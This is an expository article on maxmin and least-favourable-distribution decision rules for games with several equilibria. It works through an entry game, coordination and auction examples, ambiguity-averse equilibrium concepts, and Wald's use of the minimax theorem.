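# Maxmin and least-favourable-distribution rules for decisions when a game has several equilibria

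## Games with several equilibria and the decisions they complicate

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only its own. Many games have more than one equilibrium, which economists call equilibrium multiplicity, and the theory often gives no reason to expect one over another. This matters to anyone acting on the prediction, because a subsidy or a contract may do well in one equilibrium and badly in another. One way to choose is to use a maxmin rule, under which the decision maker judges each option by how it does in the worst equilibrium, or under the worst probability distribution over outcomes, that the model allows, and picks the option that does best by that measure. The least favourable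 distribution is the one that leaves the decision maker worst off even after her best reply to it.

### Games and equilibria

Nash (1950) defined equilibrium in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. Each player has a finite list of pure strategies (definite courses of action), and each combination of strategies, one per player, determines a payment to every player. A player may also randomise over the list, which Nash called a mixed strategy, and payments are then replaced by their expected values. One combination "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself.

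Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, but a game may have more than one. In two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, having several equilibria hardly matters because they all give each player the same expected payoff. Nash added that this equality of payoffs "need not occur in general".

The selection mechanism is whatever determines which equilibrium the players end up in. It could be habit, history or a public announcement. It may be random, and it may work differently from one case to the next. In *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*, Cooper (2002) describes a common way to model it, the "sunspot", which is a random signal that doesn't affect payoffs but that all players see and use to coordinate. Cooper finds this somewhat unappealing because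 it brings a lot of coordination to what was supposed to be a coordination problem.

### Risk and ambiguity

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice, can handle uncertainty. As described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it starts from a utility function, which gives each consequence a number, and a probability function. The decision maker multiplies each consequence's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. A prior is the probability distribution she holds before seeing any data.

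So the theory needs probabilities. According to Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists speak of risk when the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities, or at least finds it suitable to act as if she did. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk from a kind of uncertainty that numerical probabilities cannot represent, and Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that this uncertainty affects behaviour. He held that in some situations many reasonable people choose in a deliberate and orderly way, but nobody could infer any probabilities from their choices.

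For example, suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or blue, in an unknown mix. A person is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 on red and a bet that pays 1 on blue, but strictly prefers a sure payment of ½ to either. Payoffs are in units of utility, so ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this preference. If she had a single prior, her indifference would mean that she gave each colour probability ½. Each bet would then be worth ½ to her, and she would have no reason to prefer the sure payment. No single prior fits her choices, yet they are not foolish. Uncertainty that a decision maker does not describe by a single probability distribution is called ambiguity.

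### Jovanovic's entry game

Ignorance about equilibrium selection looks a lot like ignorance about the urn. Economists most often show this with an example from Jovanovic (1989), *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*. The version here is from Epstein and Seo (2015), *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, who pose it as a problem for a policymaker.

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Firm 1's entry cost is c₁ and firm 2's is c₂. If both enter, each earns √η before costs, where η (eta) is between 0 and 1. The first payoff in each cell is firm 1's.

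| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, −c₂ |
| **Firm 1 enters** | −c₁, 0 | √η − c₁, √η − c₂ |

A firm that enters alone earns nothing and loses its entry cost. Each firm therefore needs the other, like two shops on an empty street that can only draw a crowd together. The firms know both costs, but the policymaker sees neither. She is confident that the costs are independent and uniform on [0, 1], meaning that every value in that range is equally likely.

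"Neither enters" is always an equilibrium, since a firm cannot gain by entering alone. "Both enter" is an equilibrium when neither firm would gain by withdrawing, that is, when c₁ ≤ √η and c₂ ≤ √η. Only one firm entering is never an equilibrium, except in the zero-probability case where that firm's cost is zero, because it would do better to leave.

The possible cost pairs form a square with sides of length 1. The pairs that allow both equilibria fill a smaller square in one corner, with sides of length √η and area η. So there are two equilibria with probability η, and "neither enters" is the only equilibrium with probability 1 − η.

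Both firms enter only if their costs fall in the small square and they settle on the equilibrium in which both enter. Let p(c₁, c₂) be the probability that they settle on entry when their costs are c₁ and c₂. The model requires only that p lie between 0 and 1. The probability q that both firms enter is p added up (integrated) over the small square. If the firms never settle on entry, q = 0, and if they always do, q equals the square's area, η. Every value in between is also possible, because setting p to the same fraction t throughout the square gives q = tη. The theory therefore restricts q only to the interval [0, η]. This interval is the policymaker's candidate set, the set of possibilities she must consider. For example, if η = 0.64, both firms can enter only when both costs are below 0.8, and q can be anything from 0 to 0.64.

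This derivation leaves out mixed strategies. When both costs are below √η, there is a third equilibrium, in which firm 1 enters with probability c₂/√η and firm 2 with probability c₁/√η, and each is indifferent about entering. One firm may then enter alone, so the policymaker would have a third kind of outcome to plan for. Epstein and Seo set this equilibrium aside. In an earlier working paper, *Bayesian Inference and Non-Bayesian Prediction and Choice* (2013), they give as reasons that pure strategies are easier to compute with and arguably more intuitive.

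The policymaker thus treats the costs as risk and selection as ambiguity, although she observes neither. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016), in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*, concede that one may question this asymmetry. They defend it on the grounds that she at least knows what the costs are, even if she cannot see them. A full theory of selection may exist in principle, but she could not name the variables in it.

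Past data are of limited help. If a policymaker sees a market that no firm has entered, the costs may have been too high, or the firms may have settled on the worse of two equilibria. Cooper considers a variant in which both players face the same cost. If they coordinate on taking part with some fixed probability whenever they can, a researcher can estimate the product of that probability and the payoff parameter, but not the two separately. For some decisions the product is enough, since q is itself such a product. But the frequency of entry in past markets predicts entry in the next market only if selection there works as it did before, and a policymaker who cannot say what drives selection has little basis for assuming so.

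### Three people who face the same multiplicity

The decision problem depends on who is deciding. An outside policymaker takes the game as given. Her choice does not affect which equilibria exist, and her optimism or caution does not influence which one the firms play. Her options amount to bets on the outcome. Epstein and Seo model a policy this way, as a rule that assigns a payoff to each pattern of entry across markets.

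A designer who could see the firms' costs could change the game by promising any firm that enters alone its cost back plus a small bonus. When both costs are below √η, each firm then prefers to enter whatever the other does, so "neither enters" is no longer an equilibrium. Both enter, and she never has to pay. A designer who assumes that the firms will play her favourite equilibrium anyway sees no point in the promise, while one who fears the worst equilibrium (economists call this adversarial selection) may value it highly.

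Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, showed that this difference affects the revelation principle, a standard simplification in mechanism design. The principle lets a designer replace any game, at no loss to herself, with one in which the participants merely report their private information. But the reporting game may have an additional equilibrium in which everyone lies, and a game with an extra message can sometimes remove it. Whitmeyer proved that a designer who always assumes her favourite equilibrium never loses by using the simpler game, but that any other designer does better with a more complicated game in some environments.

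Many practical problems fall between these two positions. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, considers a planner who decides which households in Indian villages to target with information about microfinance. A household is more inclined to take a loan if its neighbours do, so the same allocation can lead to high or low take-up. Wang found this reinforcement in 16 of the 43 villages in the data. The planner does not set the rules by which households interact, but the information changes what households want, so each allocation has its own set of equilibria.

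For a firm inside the game, predicting the equilibrium means predicting what the other firm expects it to do. A firm that prepares for the worst assumes that the other will stay out, and so stays out itself. If both reason this way, their caution brings about the outcome they feared, and neither enters even where entry would have been profitable for both. In Cooper's variant, the players' pessimism or optimism about each other selects the equilibrium. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) studies cautious players who cannot form a distribution over what they face and follow the worst-case principle of the statistician Abraham Wald. However, these players face ambiguity about one another's types rather than about which equilibrium will be selected.

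### Two policies

The outside policymaker is the simplest of the three, and a small example will do for her. She must choose between two policies before she knows whether the firms will enter. Policy A might be a road that is useful only if the shops open, and policy B a public service that matters most if they do not. The payoffs are hers, in units of utility:

| | Both firms enter | Neither enters |
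|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Policy B** | 2 | 6 |

Neither policy changes the firms' payoffs, so the game and the interval [0, η] are the same under both. Assume also that she knows η. If both firms enter with probability q, the expected payoffs are:

- Policy A: 10q + 0(1 − q) = 10q
- Policy B: 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q

A is better when 10q > 6 − 4q, that is, when 14q > 6, or q > 3/7 (about 0.43).

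If η is no more than 3/7, then q cannot exceed 3/7, and B is at least as good as A however the firms select. With η = 0.25, A's expected payoff is at most 2.5 and B's is at least 5, so she can choose B without knowing how the firms select in the quarter of cases that have several equilibria.

With η = 0.64, the policymaker cannot tell whether A or B is better. If the firms never settle on entry, A is worth 0 and B is worth 6. If they settle on it whenever they can, A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 3.44. A is better if the firms settle on entry in more than about 67% of the cases that allow it, but she has no theory of how often they do.

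In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, Blevins and Jeong (2026) offer some evidence on how often real decisions resemble the second case. They searched for equilibria at more than 100 million combinations of parameter values in a richer model, in which two firms enter and leave a market over time. Most combinations had a single equilibrium, but the share with several reached 16% where the market could not profitably sustain both firms, and the firms discounted the future at standard rates and could revise their decisions reasonably often.

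They then simulated an entry subsidy at 10,000 parameter combinations with several equilibria. Where at least two stable equilibria remained after the subsidy, its predicted effect on how much of the time both firms are active was the same in all of them in at least 90% of cases. Its predicted effect on how much of the time firm 1 is active was another matter: in the median case the predictions differed by about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stable equilibria mostly come in mirror-image pairs, one favouring each firm. A regulator who only counts firms could therefore disregard selection in most of these cases, while one who cares which firm survives could not. (The model treats the firms as identical, and Blevins and Jeong warn that the agreement on totals need not hold otherwise.)

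### Possible responses

A policymaker with η = 0.64 could assume a selection, for example that firms enter together whenever they can. This fixes q at η and lets her maximize expected utility as usual, but her answer is only as reliable as the assumption. Epstein and Seo share the view that analysts should not adopt such assumptions merely for convenience. She could instead put a prior on the selection mechanism, which also yields a single value of q but requires her to assign probabilities to something she says she does not understand. Or she could leave q unspecified and look for the policy that holds up best against every selection the theory allows.

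## Building a worst-case rule from a set of possible equilibria

### From a game to a guarantee

To reach a decision without specifying q, the policymaker has to decide which outcomes to guard against. She first chooses a solution concept, a criterion for deciding which combinations of choices count as possible predictions of the game. In the entry game, this is Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. She then lists the outcomes that meet the criterion, which are "neither enters" and, where the costs allow it, "both enter".

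Next she allows mixtures over the list, because the selection mechanism may be random and because she cannot see the costs. Each mixture is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the mixtures form her candidate set, P. In the entry game each distribution is determined by a value of q, so P is the interval [0, η].

She now values each option by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it can have over P:

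G(a) = min over p in P of Σ p(ω) · u(a, ω)

Here a is an option, ω (omega) is an outcome, p(ω) is the outcome's probability and u(a, ω) is her payoff. The sum runs over all outcomes. The maxmin rule picks the option with the highest G(a).

The expected payoffs were 10q for policy A and 6 − 4q for policy B. A does worst at q = 0, which is always in the candidate set, so its guarantee is 0 whatever η is. B does worst at q = η, so its guarantee is 6 − 4η.

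| | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B |
|---|---|---|
| **η = 0.4** | 0 | 4.4 |
| **η = 1** | 0 | 2 |

She chooses B both times, but the rule does much more work at η = 1. At η = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 3/7, B is better however the firms select. At η = 1 the firms can always afford to enter together, A might be worth 10, and it is only her concern with the worst case that settles the matter. Raising A's payoff from 10 to 1,000 would not change her choice. (These figures assume that she must pick one policy outright. A policymaker who can randomise between them sometimes secures more.)

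She judges each policy by its outcome at the value of q that is worst for that policy. This value differs between policies, so she is not predicting whether the firms will enter.

She needs the mixtures because she knows something about the odds. At η = 0.4, both firms can enter at most 40% of the time, which is why B's guarantee is 4.4 rather than 2. If she knew the firms' costs, she could skip the mixtures and get the same guarantees. The expected payoff of a fixed option is a weighted average of its payoffs in the individual outcomes, so no mixture can be worse than the worst outcome in it.

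### When the option changes the game

A designer's options usually change the game, and then each option a has its own set of equilibria, E(a).

This creates a difficulty for standard decision theory, which assumes that the decision maker's choice does not affect the state of the world. An equilibrium cannot serve as the state, because an equilibrium under one option may not exist under another. The solution is to define a state as a function s that picks one equilibrium s(a) from E(a) for every option a. This function describes how the players would respond to each option. It is fixed before the decision maker chooses, even though she does not know it.

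Suppose a designer knows that both costs are below √η. She earns 10 if both firms enter and nothing otherwise. She can do nothing, or she can spend 1 on setting up the promise to compensate any firm that enters alone, which leaves "both enter" as the only equilibrium. There are then two states:

| | The firms enter together under either option | The firms enter only with the promise |
|---|---|---|
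| **Do nothing** | 10 | 0 |
| **Make the promise** | 9 | 9 |

The guarantees are 0 and 9, so the maxmin rule recommends the promise.

The same result comes from looking at each option by itself. Under state s, the payoff of option a depends only on s(a). As s ranges over all the functions, s(a) takes every value in E(a). Hence

min over s of u(a, s(a)) = min over e in E(a) of u(a, e)

and the designer can find the worst equilibrium option by option without ever listing the functions. One state is in fact worst for every option at once, namely the function that assigns to each option its own worst equilibrium.

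That argument assumes the designer can't rule out any of the functions, which is a strong assumption about how little she knows. If she has watched these two firms enter together for years without any promise, she may doubt that they would stop. If she rules out the second state for that reason, her decision reverses. Wang recounts that earlier studies made roughly this kind of assumption. They assumed that the players always play one particular equilibrium, or that either the equilibrium or the selection mechanism stays the same after a policy change. Wang objects that researchers can't test these assumptions, and defines the selection mechanism as a function of the policy, with no restriction on how it changes.

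In Wang's village model the worst equilibrium is easy to describe. Household i takes a loan with probability σᵢ, where

σᵢ = F(αᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ σⱼ)

The term αᵢ depends on the household's circumstances and on who receives the information, βᵢⱼ is the strength of neighbour j's influence on household i, and F is the distribution of private reasons for not borrowing. An equilibrium is a list of probabilities that satisfies all these equations. Because no βᵢⱼ is negative, a higher probability for one household never lowers another's. By a theorem of Tarski's, there is then a lowest equilibrium, in which every household's probability is at least as low as in any other. If the planner cares about average take-up, this is her worst case, and she can ignore the other equilibria.

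Wang chose an allocation for each of the 16 villages with reinforcement by approximately maximizing take-up in the lowest equilibrium. The estimated model predicts 20% to 270% more take-up than under the allocation a local NGO had used, with an average gain of 116%. Even the lowest predicted take-up under the new allocation was above the highest under the old one, so the model predicts an improvement whichever equilibrium each village selects. Nobody has tried the new allocations in the villages.

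Russell (2020), in *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies*, states the rule for any model that leaves outcomes partly undetermined, including entry games. Each policy has a range of values across the possible states. Russell calls the lowest value, as a function of the policy, the lower envelope, and the maxmin policy maximizes it. A state here also includes the distribution of unobserved variables, such as the firms' costs, which policies do not affect. High costs might be bad for one policy and good for another, so there may be no single state that is worst for every policy, unlike in the designer's problem.

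### The choice of solution concept

The guarantee depends heavily on the solution concept chosen in the first step. A looser concept admits more outcomes, and adding outcomes can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

*Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* (Klibanoff, 1996) contains a small coordination game that can be described as two firms each choosing a new or an old technology. Each firm earns 2 if both choose the new one, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if their choices differ.

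The game has two pure equilibria, "both new" and "both old". It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm chooses the new technology with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3.

Correlated equilibrium is a looser concept. A mediator draws a combination of choices from a known distribution and privately tells each firm its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither firm gains by disobeying when it expects the other to obey. Suppose the mediator recommends "both new" with probability 1/7, "firm 1 new, firm 2 old" with probability 2/7, and "both old" with probability 4/7. When firm 1 hears "new", it gives probability 1/3 to firm 2 having heard the same. It expects 2/3 whether it obeys or not, so it gains nothing by disobeying. Firm 2 is also indifferent when it hears "old". When firm 1 hears "old" or firm 2 hears "new", it knows what the other firm will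 do.

Rationalizability is less restrictive still. The rationalizable strategies are those left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies. In this game every strategy survives. A firm should choose "new" if it expects "new" and "old" if it expects "old", but nothing makes the firms' expectations match.

Now consider two outside planners. One wants the firms' total payoff to be high. The other only wants to avoid the outcome in which firm 1 chooses the new technology and firm 2 the old one, perhaps because she would have to pay for an adapter. Their worst cases are:

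| Solution concept | Lowest expected total payoff | Highest probability of "firm 1 new, firm 2 old" |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure Nash equilibrium** | 2 | 0 |
| **Mixed Nash equilibrium** | 4/3 | 2/9 |
| **Correlated equilibrium** | 4/3 | 2/7 |
| **Rationalizable play** | 0 | 1 |

The planner who wants to avoid the adapter can ignore it under pure Nash equilibrium, but under rationalizability must allow for the possibility that it is certain. Moving from mixed to correlated equilibrium makes no difference to the other planner, so the effect of loosening the solution concept depends on what the decision maker cares about as well as on the game.

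The policymaker in the entry game has the same problem. If both costs are below √η, entering and staying out are both rationalizable, so one firm may enter alone. Suppose policy B yields nothing when that happens. Its guarantee at η = 0.4 then falls from 4.4 to 3.6, because the firms may now miscoordinate whenever entry is possible, which is 40% of the time.

The appropriate concept depends on what the players can plausibly know. Nash equilibrium requires them to have correct expectations about one another, which is reasonable for firms that have dealt with each other for years. Rationalizability requires only common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the players maximize their expected payoffs, all know that the others do, all know that the others know it, and so on. Even this may be a strong assumption for strangers who meet once.

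### A player who removes irrational strategies first

A player in the game can use the same construction, replacing the equilibria with the other players' strategies. In *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, Mass (2018) proposes that the player first remove every strategy that is not rationalizable and then apply the maxmin rule to those that remain.

One of Mass's examples is a game about a package. A sender leaves it at place A, B or C. A receiver, who does not know where it is, sends one or two drivers to look for it. If a driver finds it, sender and receiver each gain 10. The receiver pays 3 for a driver to A or B and 14 for a driver to C. (The numbers are chosen here to fit Mass's conditions, which are stated in symbols.) The receiver's payoffs are:

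| Drivers go to | Package at A | Package at B | Package at C | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **B** | −3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| **C** | −14 | −14 | −4 | −14 |
| **A and B** | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| **A and C** | −7 | −17 | −7 | −17 |
| **B and C** | −17 | −7 | −7 | −17 |

If the receiver applies the maxmin rule directly, her best guarantee is −3, which she gets by sending one driver to either A or B. She avoids sending two drivers because the package might be at C.

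The sender has no reason to leave the package at C. A driver to C costs more than the package is worth, so the receiver never sends one, whatever she believes. A sender who understands this knows that nobody will collect a package from C, so A or B gives the sender a better chance under any belief about where the drivers will go. We can therefore remove C from the sender's options and delete the third column of the table. Sending drivers to both A and B now yields 4 for certain, which raises the receiver's guarantee from −3 to 4, though she gives up the 7 she could have had by guessing correctly.

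The removal step assumes that the sender maximizes expected payoff, and the result is less secure if the sender is also a maxmin player. Suppose the sender thinks the receiver may send a driver to A, to B or to both. Leaving the package at A earns nothing if a driver goes only to B, and leaving it at B earns nothing if a driver goes only to A. The lowest payoff is therefore 0 at all three places, so a maxmin sender who must choose one without randomising has no reason to avoid C. If the package might be at C, sending two drivers guarantees the receiver only −6. The problem disappears if the sender can toss a coin between A and B, which earns at least 5 on average. Klibanoff proved more generally that if players can randomise, the same strategies survive repeated removal for maxmin players as for players who maximize expected payoff. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) examines more broadly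 what players will do if they are all maxmin players and commonly believe this of one another.

Mass also applies the rule to a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each of two bidders values the object at 0 with probability p and at 1 otherwise, and the bidder with the higher value wins ties. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 who also bids 0 wins whenever her rival's value is 0, so she earns at least p on average. A bid above 1 − p earns less than p even if it always wins, so no rational bidder makes one. The highest rationalizable bid is therefore 1 − p.

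The worst case for a bidder with value 1 is that a rival of equal value bids 1 − p. Outbidding that rival would leave her with less than p, so she bids 0 and doesn't try to beat such rivals. With p = 0.4, she guards against a bid of 0.6, although a rival who follows the same rule will also bid 0.

Her belief fits no equilibrium. If one high-value bidder were sure to bid 0.6, the other would bid 0, and the first could then win with a much smaller bid. Mass justifies guarding against behaviour that equilibrium rules out by drawing on Pearce and Bernheim, who introduced rationalizability in 1984. Common knowledge of rationality implies only that players use rationalizable strategies, not that they play an equilibrium. To expect a particular equilibrium, a player must also be able to work out what the others expect, and she often cannot when there are several equilibria and none stands out. This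 is a good argument when bidders meet for the first time, but it is weaker when they meet repeatedly, because they would notice that nobody ever bids 0.6.

### When every player is ambiguity-averse

Mass's rule is advice to a single player. Other economists have looked for an equilibrium in which every player is ambiguity-averse and maximizes her worst-case expected payoff over a set of beliefs about the others. These economists differ on how closely those beliefs must match what the others do.

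*Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) requires only that at least one distribution in a player's set put all its weight on strategies that are optimal for the opponent. Klibanoff requires the set to include the opponents' actual strategies. If every player's set contains only those strategies, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and if every set contains all possible play, everyone plays a maxmin strategy. *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1995) is stricter and allows a player to consider only strategies that are best replies for the others.

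In the package game, suppose the sender tosses a coin to choose between A and B, but the receiver thinks the package could be anywhere. The receiver sends one driver, also choosing between A and B by coin toss. The sender expects this and has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium in Klibanoff's sense, because the receiver considers the sender's actual strategy possible. It is not an equilibrium in Lo's sense, because the receiver also considers C possible, even though leaving the package there is never a best reply. Klibanoff also proposed a narrower version that limits beliefs to rationalizable play, anticipating the first step of Mass's rule by two decades.

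Lo proved that in a two-player game, any equilibrium meeting these strict requirements contains a Nash equilibrium in which the same strategies are optimal, so someone who sees only how the game is played cannot tell cautious players from ordinary ones. The result can fail with more players. In Lo's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from betraying a cooperative partner depends on an unknown state that favours one prisoner when it hurts the other. Each prisoner fears the state that is bad for her, so both cooperate, which two expected-utility maximizers who agreed on the odds would never do.

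The looser definitions have the opposite problem. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, object that these definitions admit many equilibria, some of which rest on extreme pessimism, and predict no more sharply than Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium in Klibanoff's sense, so adopting Klibanoff's concept cannot shrink an outside policymaker's candidate set or raise her guarantees.

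## The least favourable distribution and the minimax theorem

At η = 1, the policymaker could guarantee at most 2 by picking a single policy. She can guarantee more than 4 by randomising, and the easiest way to see how is to treat the worst case as an opponent's move.

### Wald's game against Nature

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described a decision under uncertainty as a zero-sum game between the decision maker and an imaginary opponent, Nature. Nature picks the probability distribution that outcomes come from, the decision maker picks what to do, and neither knows the other's choice.

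Wald's decision maker usually sees some data before she acts, so her strategy is a decision function, a rule that fixes in advance what she will do after every possible sample. For example, a buyer might decide to accept a shipment if at most 2 of 50 sampled units are defective. Wald judged these rules by their risk, which is the expected loss under a given distribution. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that such a rule can go straight from data to action without estimating anything. The policymaker in the entry game has no data, so her strategy is a policy or a lottery between policies. Nature's strategy is a value of q between 0 and η.

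Wald admitted that the analogy with a two-person game is imperfect, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But when Nature's choice is unknown, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did. People who reject this approach can still use the mathematics. Wald used it to show that, under general conditions, if a rule is not a best reply to any prior or sequence of priors, another rule does at least as well under every distribution and better under some.

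Wald's first paper on decision theory already included the least favourable distribution, according to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews. The biography also reports disagreement about how much the paper owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald himself dated the paper to 1939 and the connection with games to 1945.

### Two orders of play

Let x be the probability with which the policymaker chooses policy A. Her expected payoff is

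U(x, q) = 10xq + (1 − x)(6 − 4q) = 6(1 − x) + (14x − 4)q

Suppose first that she commits to x and Nature then replies with the worst q. The most she can secure is the lower value, max over x of min over q of U(x, q). Now reverse the order, so that Nature commits to q and she replies with her best x. She gets the upper value, min over q of max over x of U(x, q), and the q that achieves this minimum is the least favourable distribution. (Statisticians usually work with losses, which swaps the two names.)

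The lower value never exceeds the upper one, because moving second cannot hurt her. For any x and q, the worst payoff from x is at most U(x, q), which is at most the best payoff against q. Since this holds for every pair, the highest of the worst payoffs (the lower value) cannot exceed the lowest of the best payoffs (the upper value).

At η = 1 the two values are equal. If x is above 2/7, her payoff rises with q, so Nature picks q = 0 and she gets 6(1 − x). If x is below 2/7, her payoff falls with q, so Nature picks q = 1 and she gets 2 + 8x. Both payoffs are less than 30/7. At x = 2/7 her payoff is 30/7, about 4.29, for every q. If Nature chooses q first, her best reply earns the larger of 10q and 6 − 4q. This is smallest at q = 3/7, where the two are equal and she again gets 30/7.

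The pair x = 2/7 and q = 3/7 is a saddle point. She cannot gain by changing x while q stays at 3/7, and Nature cannot lower her payoff by changing q while x stays at 2/7. In symbols, a saddle point (x\*, q\*) satisfies

U(x, q\*) ≤ U(x\*, q\*) ≤ U(x\*, q) for all x and q

which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

At η = 0.4, Nature cannot choose q = 3/7. B gives a higher payoff than A however the firms select among the equilibria, so the least favourable distribution is B's worst case, q = 0.4. The policymaker chooses B with probability 1, since any weight on A would lower her guarantee, and the value is 4.4.

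| | η = 0.4 | η = 0.64 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best guarantee from a single policy** | 4.4 | 3.44 | 2 |
| **Best guarantee with randomising** | 4.4 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| **Probability of choosing A** | 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| **Least favourable q** | 0.4 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

Once η exceeds 3/7, raising it further does not make a policymaker who can randomise any worse off, because Nature gains nothing from the extra values of q.

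### The minimax theorem and its conditions

Von Neumann proved that the two values always agree if each side has finitely many options and can randomise over them. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that they agree much more widely, under these conditions:

- Both sets of strategies are convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member.
- At least one of the sets is compact. An interval of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.
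- The payoff is quasi-concave in the decision maker's strategy and quasi-convex in Nature's. This means that, for any target and any fixed move by the other side, the strategies that earn her at least the target form a convex set, and so do those with which Nature holds her to at most the target.
- The payoff does not jump in the wrong direction. If her strategies approach a limit, the payoff at the limit is at least as high as the payoffs leading up to it tend to be. For Nature's strategies, it is at least as low.

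When there are finitely many options and outcomes, expected payoffs are linear in both players' probabilities, so the last two conditions hold automatically and the policymaker only has to check the conditions on the sets.

Her own set is convex only if she can randomise. If she must choose A or B outright at η = 1, the lower value is 2 and the upper value is still 30/7. The least favourable q is still 3/7, but neither of her replies to it guarantees 30/7.

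Nature's set can also fail to be convex. Suppose the decision maker can randomise but believes that the firms either always enter or never do, so q is 0 or 1. Her guarantee with x = 2/7 is still 30/7. But if Nature must commit to a value of q first, she can get 6 when q = 0 and 10 when q = 1, so the upper value is 6. Allowing mixtures of the two selections closes the gap between 30/7 and 6 without lowering any guarantee.

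Wald shows why the theorem needs compactness with a game in which two players each name a positive integer and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. If one player commits to a lottery over integers, the other can name a number large enough to win almost certainly. The lower value is therefore −1 and the upper value is 1, even with randomisation. If one player could name only numbers up to 1,000, the other would win by naming 1,001 regardless of who committed first, so the lower and upper values would be equal.

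Compactness fails in some ordinary statistical problems too. Wald's 1949 article *Statistical Decision Functions* (which has the same title as the later book) gives the example of all normal distributions with variance 1, whose means can be arbitrarily large. Practitioners can often restrict the means to a bounded range, but Wald proved the main results under a weaker condition that does not require this. In the entry game, a missing endpoint matters less. If the policymaker could rule out q = 0.4 but nothing below it, both values would still be 4.4, but there would be no least favourable distribution, since Nature could always move closer to 0.4.

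Sion showed by example that the last condition matters when payoffs are not linear. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The maximizer gets 0 if her number is below ½ and the minimizer picks exactly 0, or if her number is ½ or more and the minimizer picks exactly 1. Otherwise she gets 1. If she moves first, the minimizer can hold her to 0, and if she moves second, she can get 1. Both sets of choices are convex and compact, and the payoff meets the shape requirements, but the two values differ because her payoff drops suddenly at ½ when the minimizer has picked 1.

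### Finding the maxmin rule from the least favourable distribution

Let p\* be a least favourable distribution in the candidate set P and x\* a maxmin rule, and suppose that the two values are equal. Then

lower value = min over p of U(x\*, p) ≤ U(x\*, p\*) ≤ max over x of U(x, p\*) = upper value

Since the two ends are equal, all the terms between them are equal too. The last inequality therefore holds with equality, so x\* is a best reply to p\*. In Wald's language, x\* is a Bayes rule against p\*, because a Bayesian with prior p\* would be willing to choose it.

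The converse is false. At q = 3/7, policies A and B and every lottery between them are worth 30/7. A Bayesian with this prior could therefore choose A, which guarantees 0, or B, which guarantees 2, but only the lottery with x = 2/7 guarantees 30/7.

Chamberlain's (2000) *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* gives the extra condition under which a Bayes rule is maxmin. Suppose that P consists of all mixtures of the distributions p₁, …, p_J, and that p\* gives them weights δ₁, …, δ_J. Let x₀ be a Bayes rule against p\*. Then x₀ is maxmin and p\* is least favourable if and only if x₀ has the same expected payoff under every pⱼ with positive weight and no lower payoff under any other pⱼ. In terms of losses, the risk of x₀ must reach its maximum at every pⱼ with positive weight.

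This is enough because, for any other rule x, the lowest payoff over the pⱼ is at most the average payoff under p\*, which is at most that of x₀, since x₀ is a best reply to p\*. By the condition, the average payoff of x₀ under p\* equals its lowest payoff, so no rule has a higher guarantee than x₀. The distribution p\* is least favourable because, under any other distribution in P, the decision maker can use x₀ and get at least as much as under p\*. This half of the proof does not need the minimax theorem.

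If x₀ is maxmin and p\* is least favourable, the chain of inequalities above shows that the average payoff of x₀ under p\* equals its lowest payoff. This is possible only if every payoff with positive weight under p\* equals the lowest one.

At η = 1, Nature puts weight 4/7 on "the firms never enter" and 3/7 on "the firms always enter". A yields 0 in the first case and 10 in the second, and B yields 6 and 2, so neither meets the condition. The lottery meets it because it yields 30/7 in both cases. At η = 0.4, all the weight is on q = 0.4, where B yields 4.4. B's payoff of 6 at q = 0 does not violate the condition because q = 0 has no weight.

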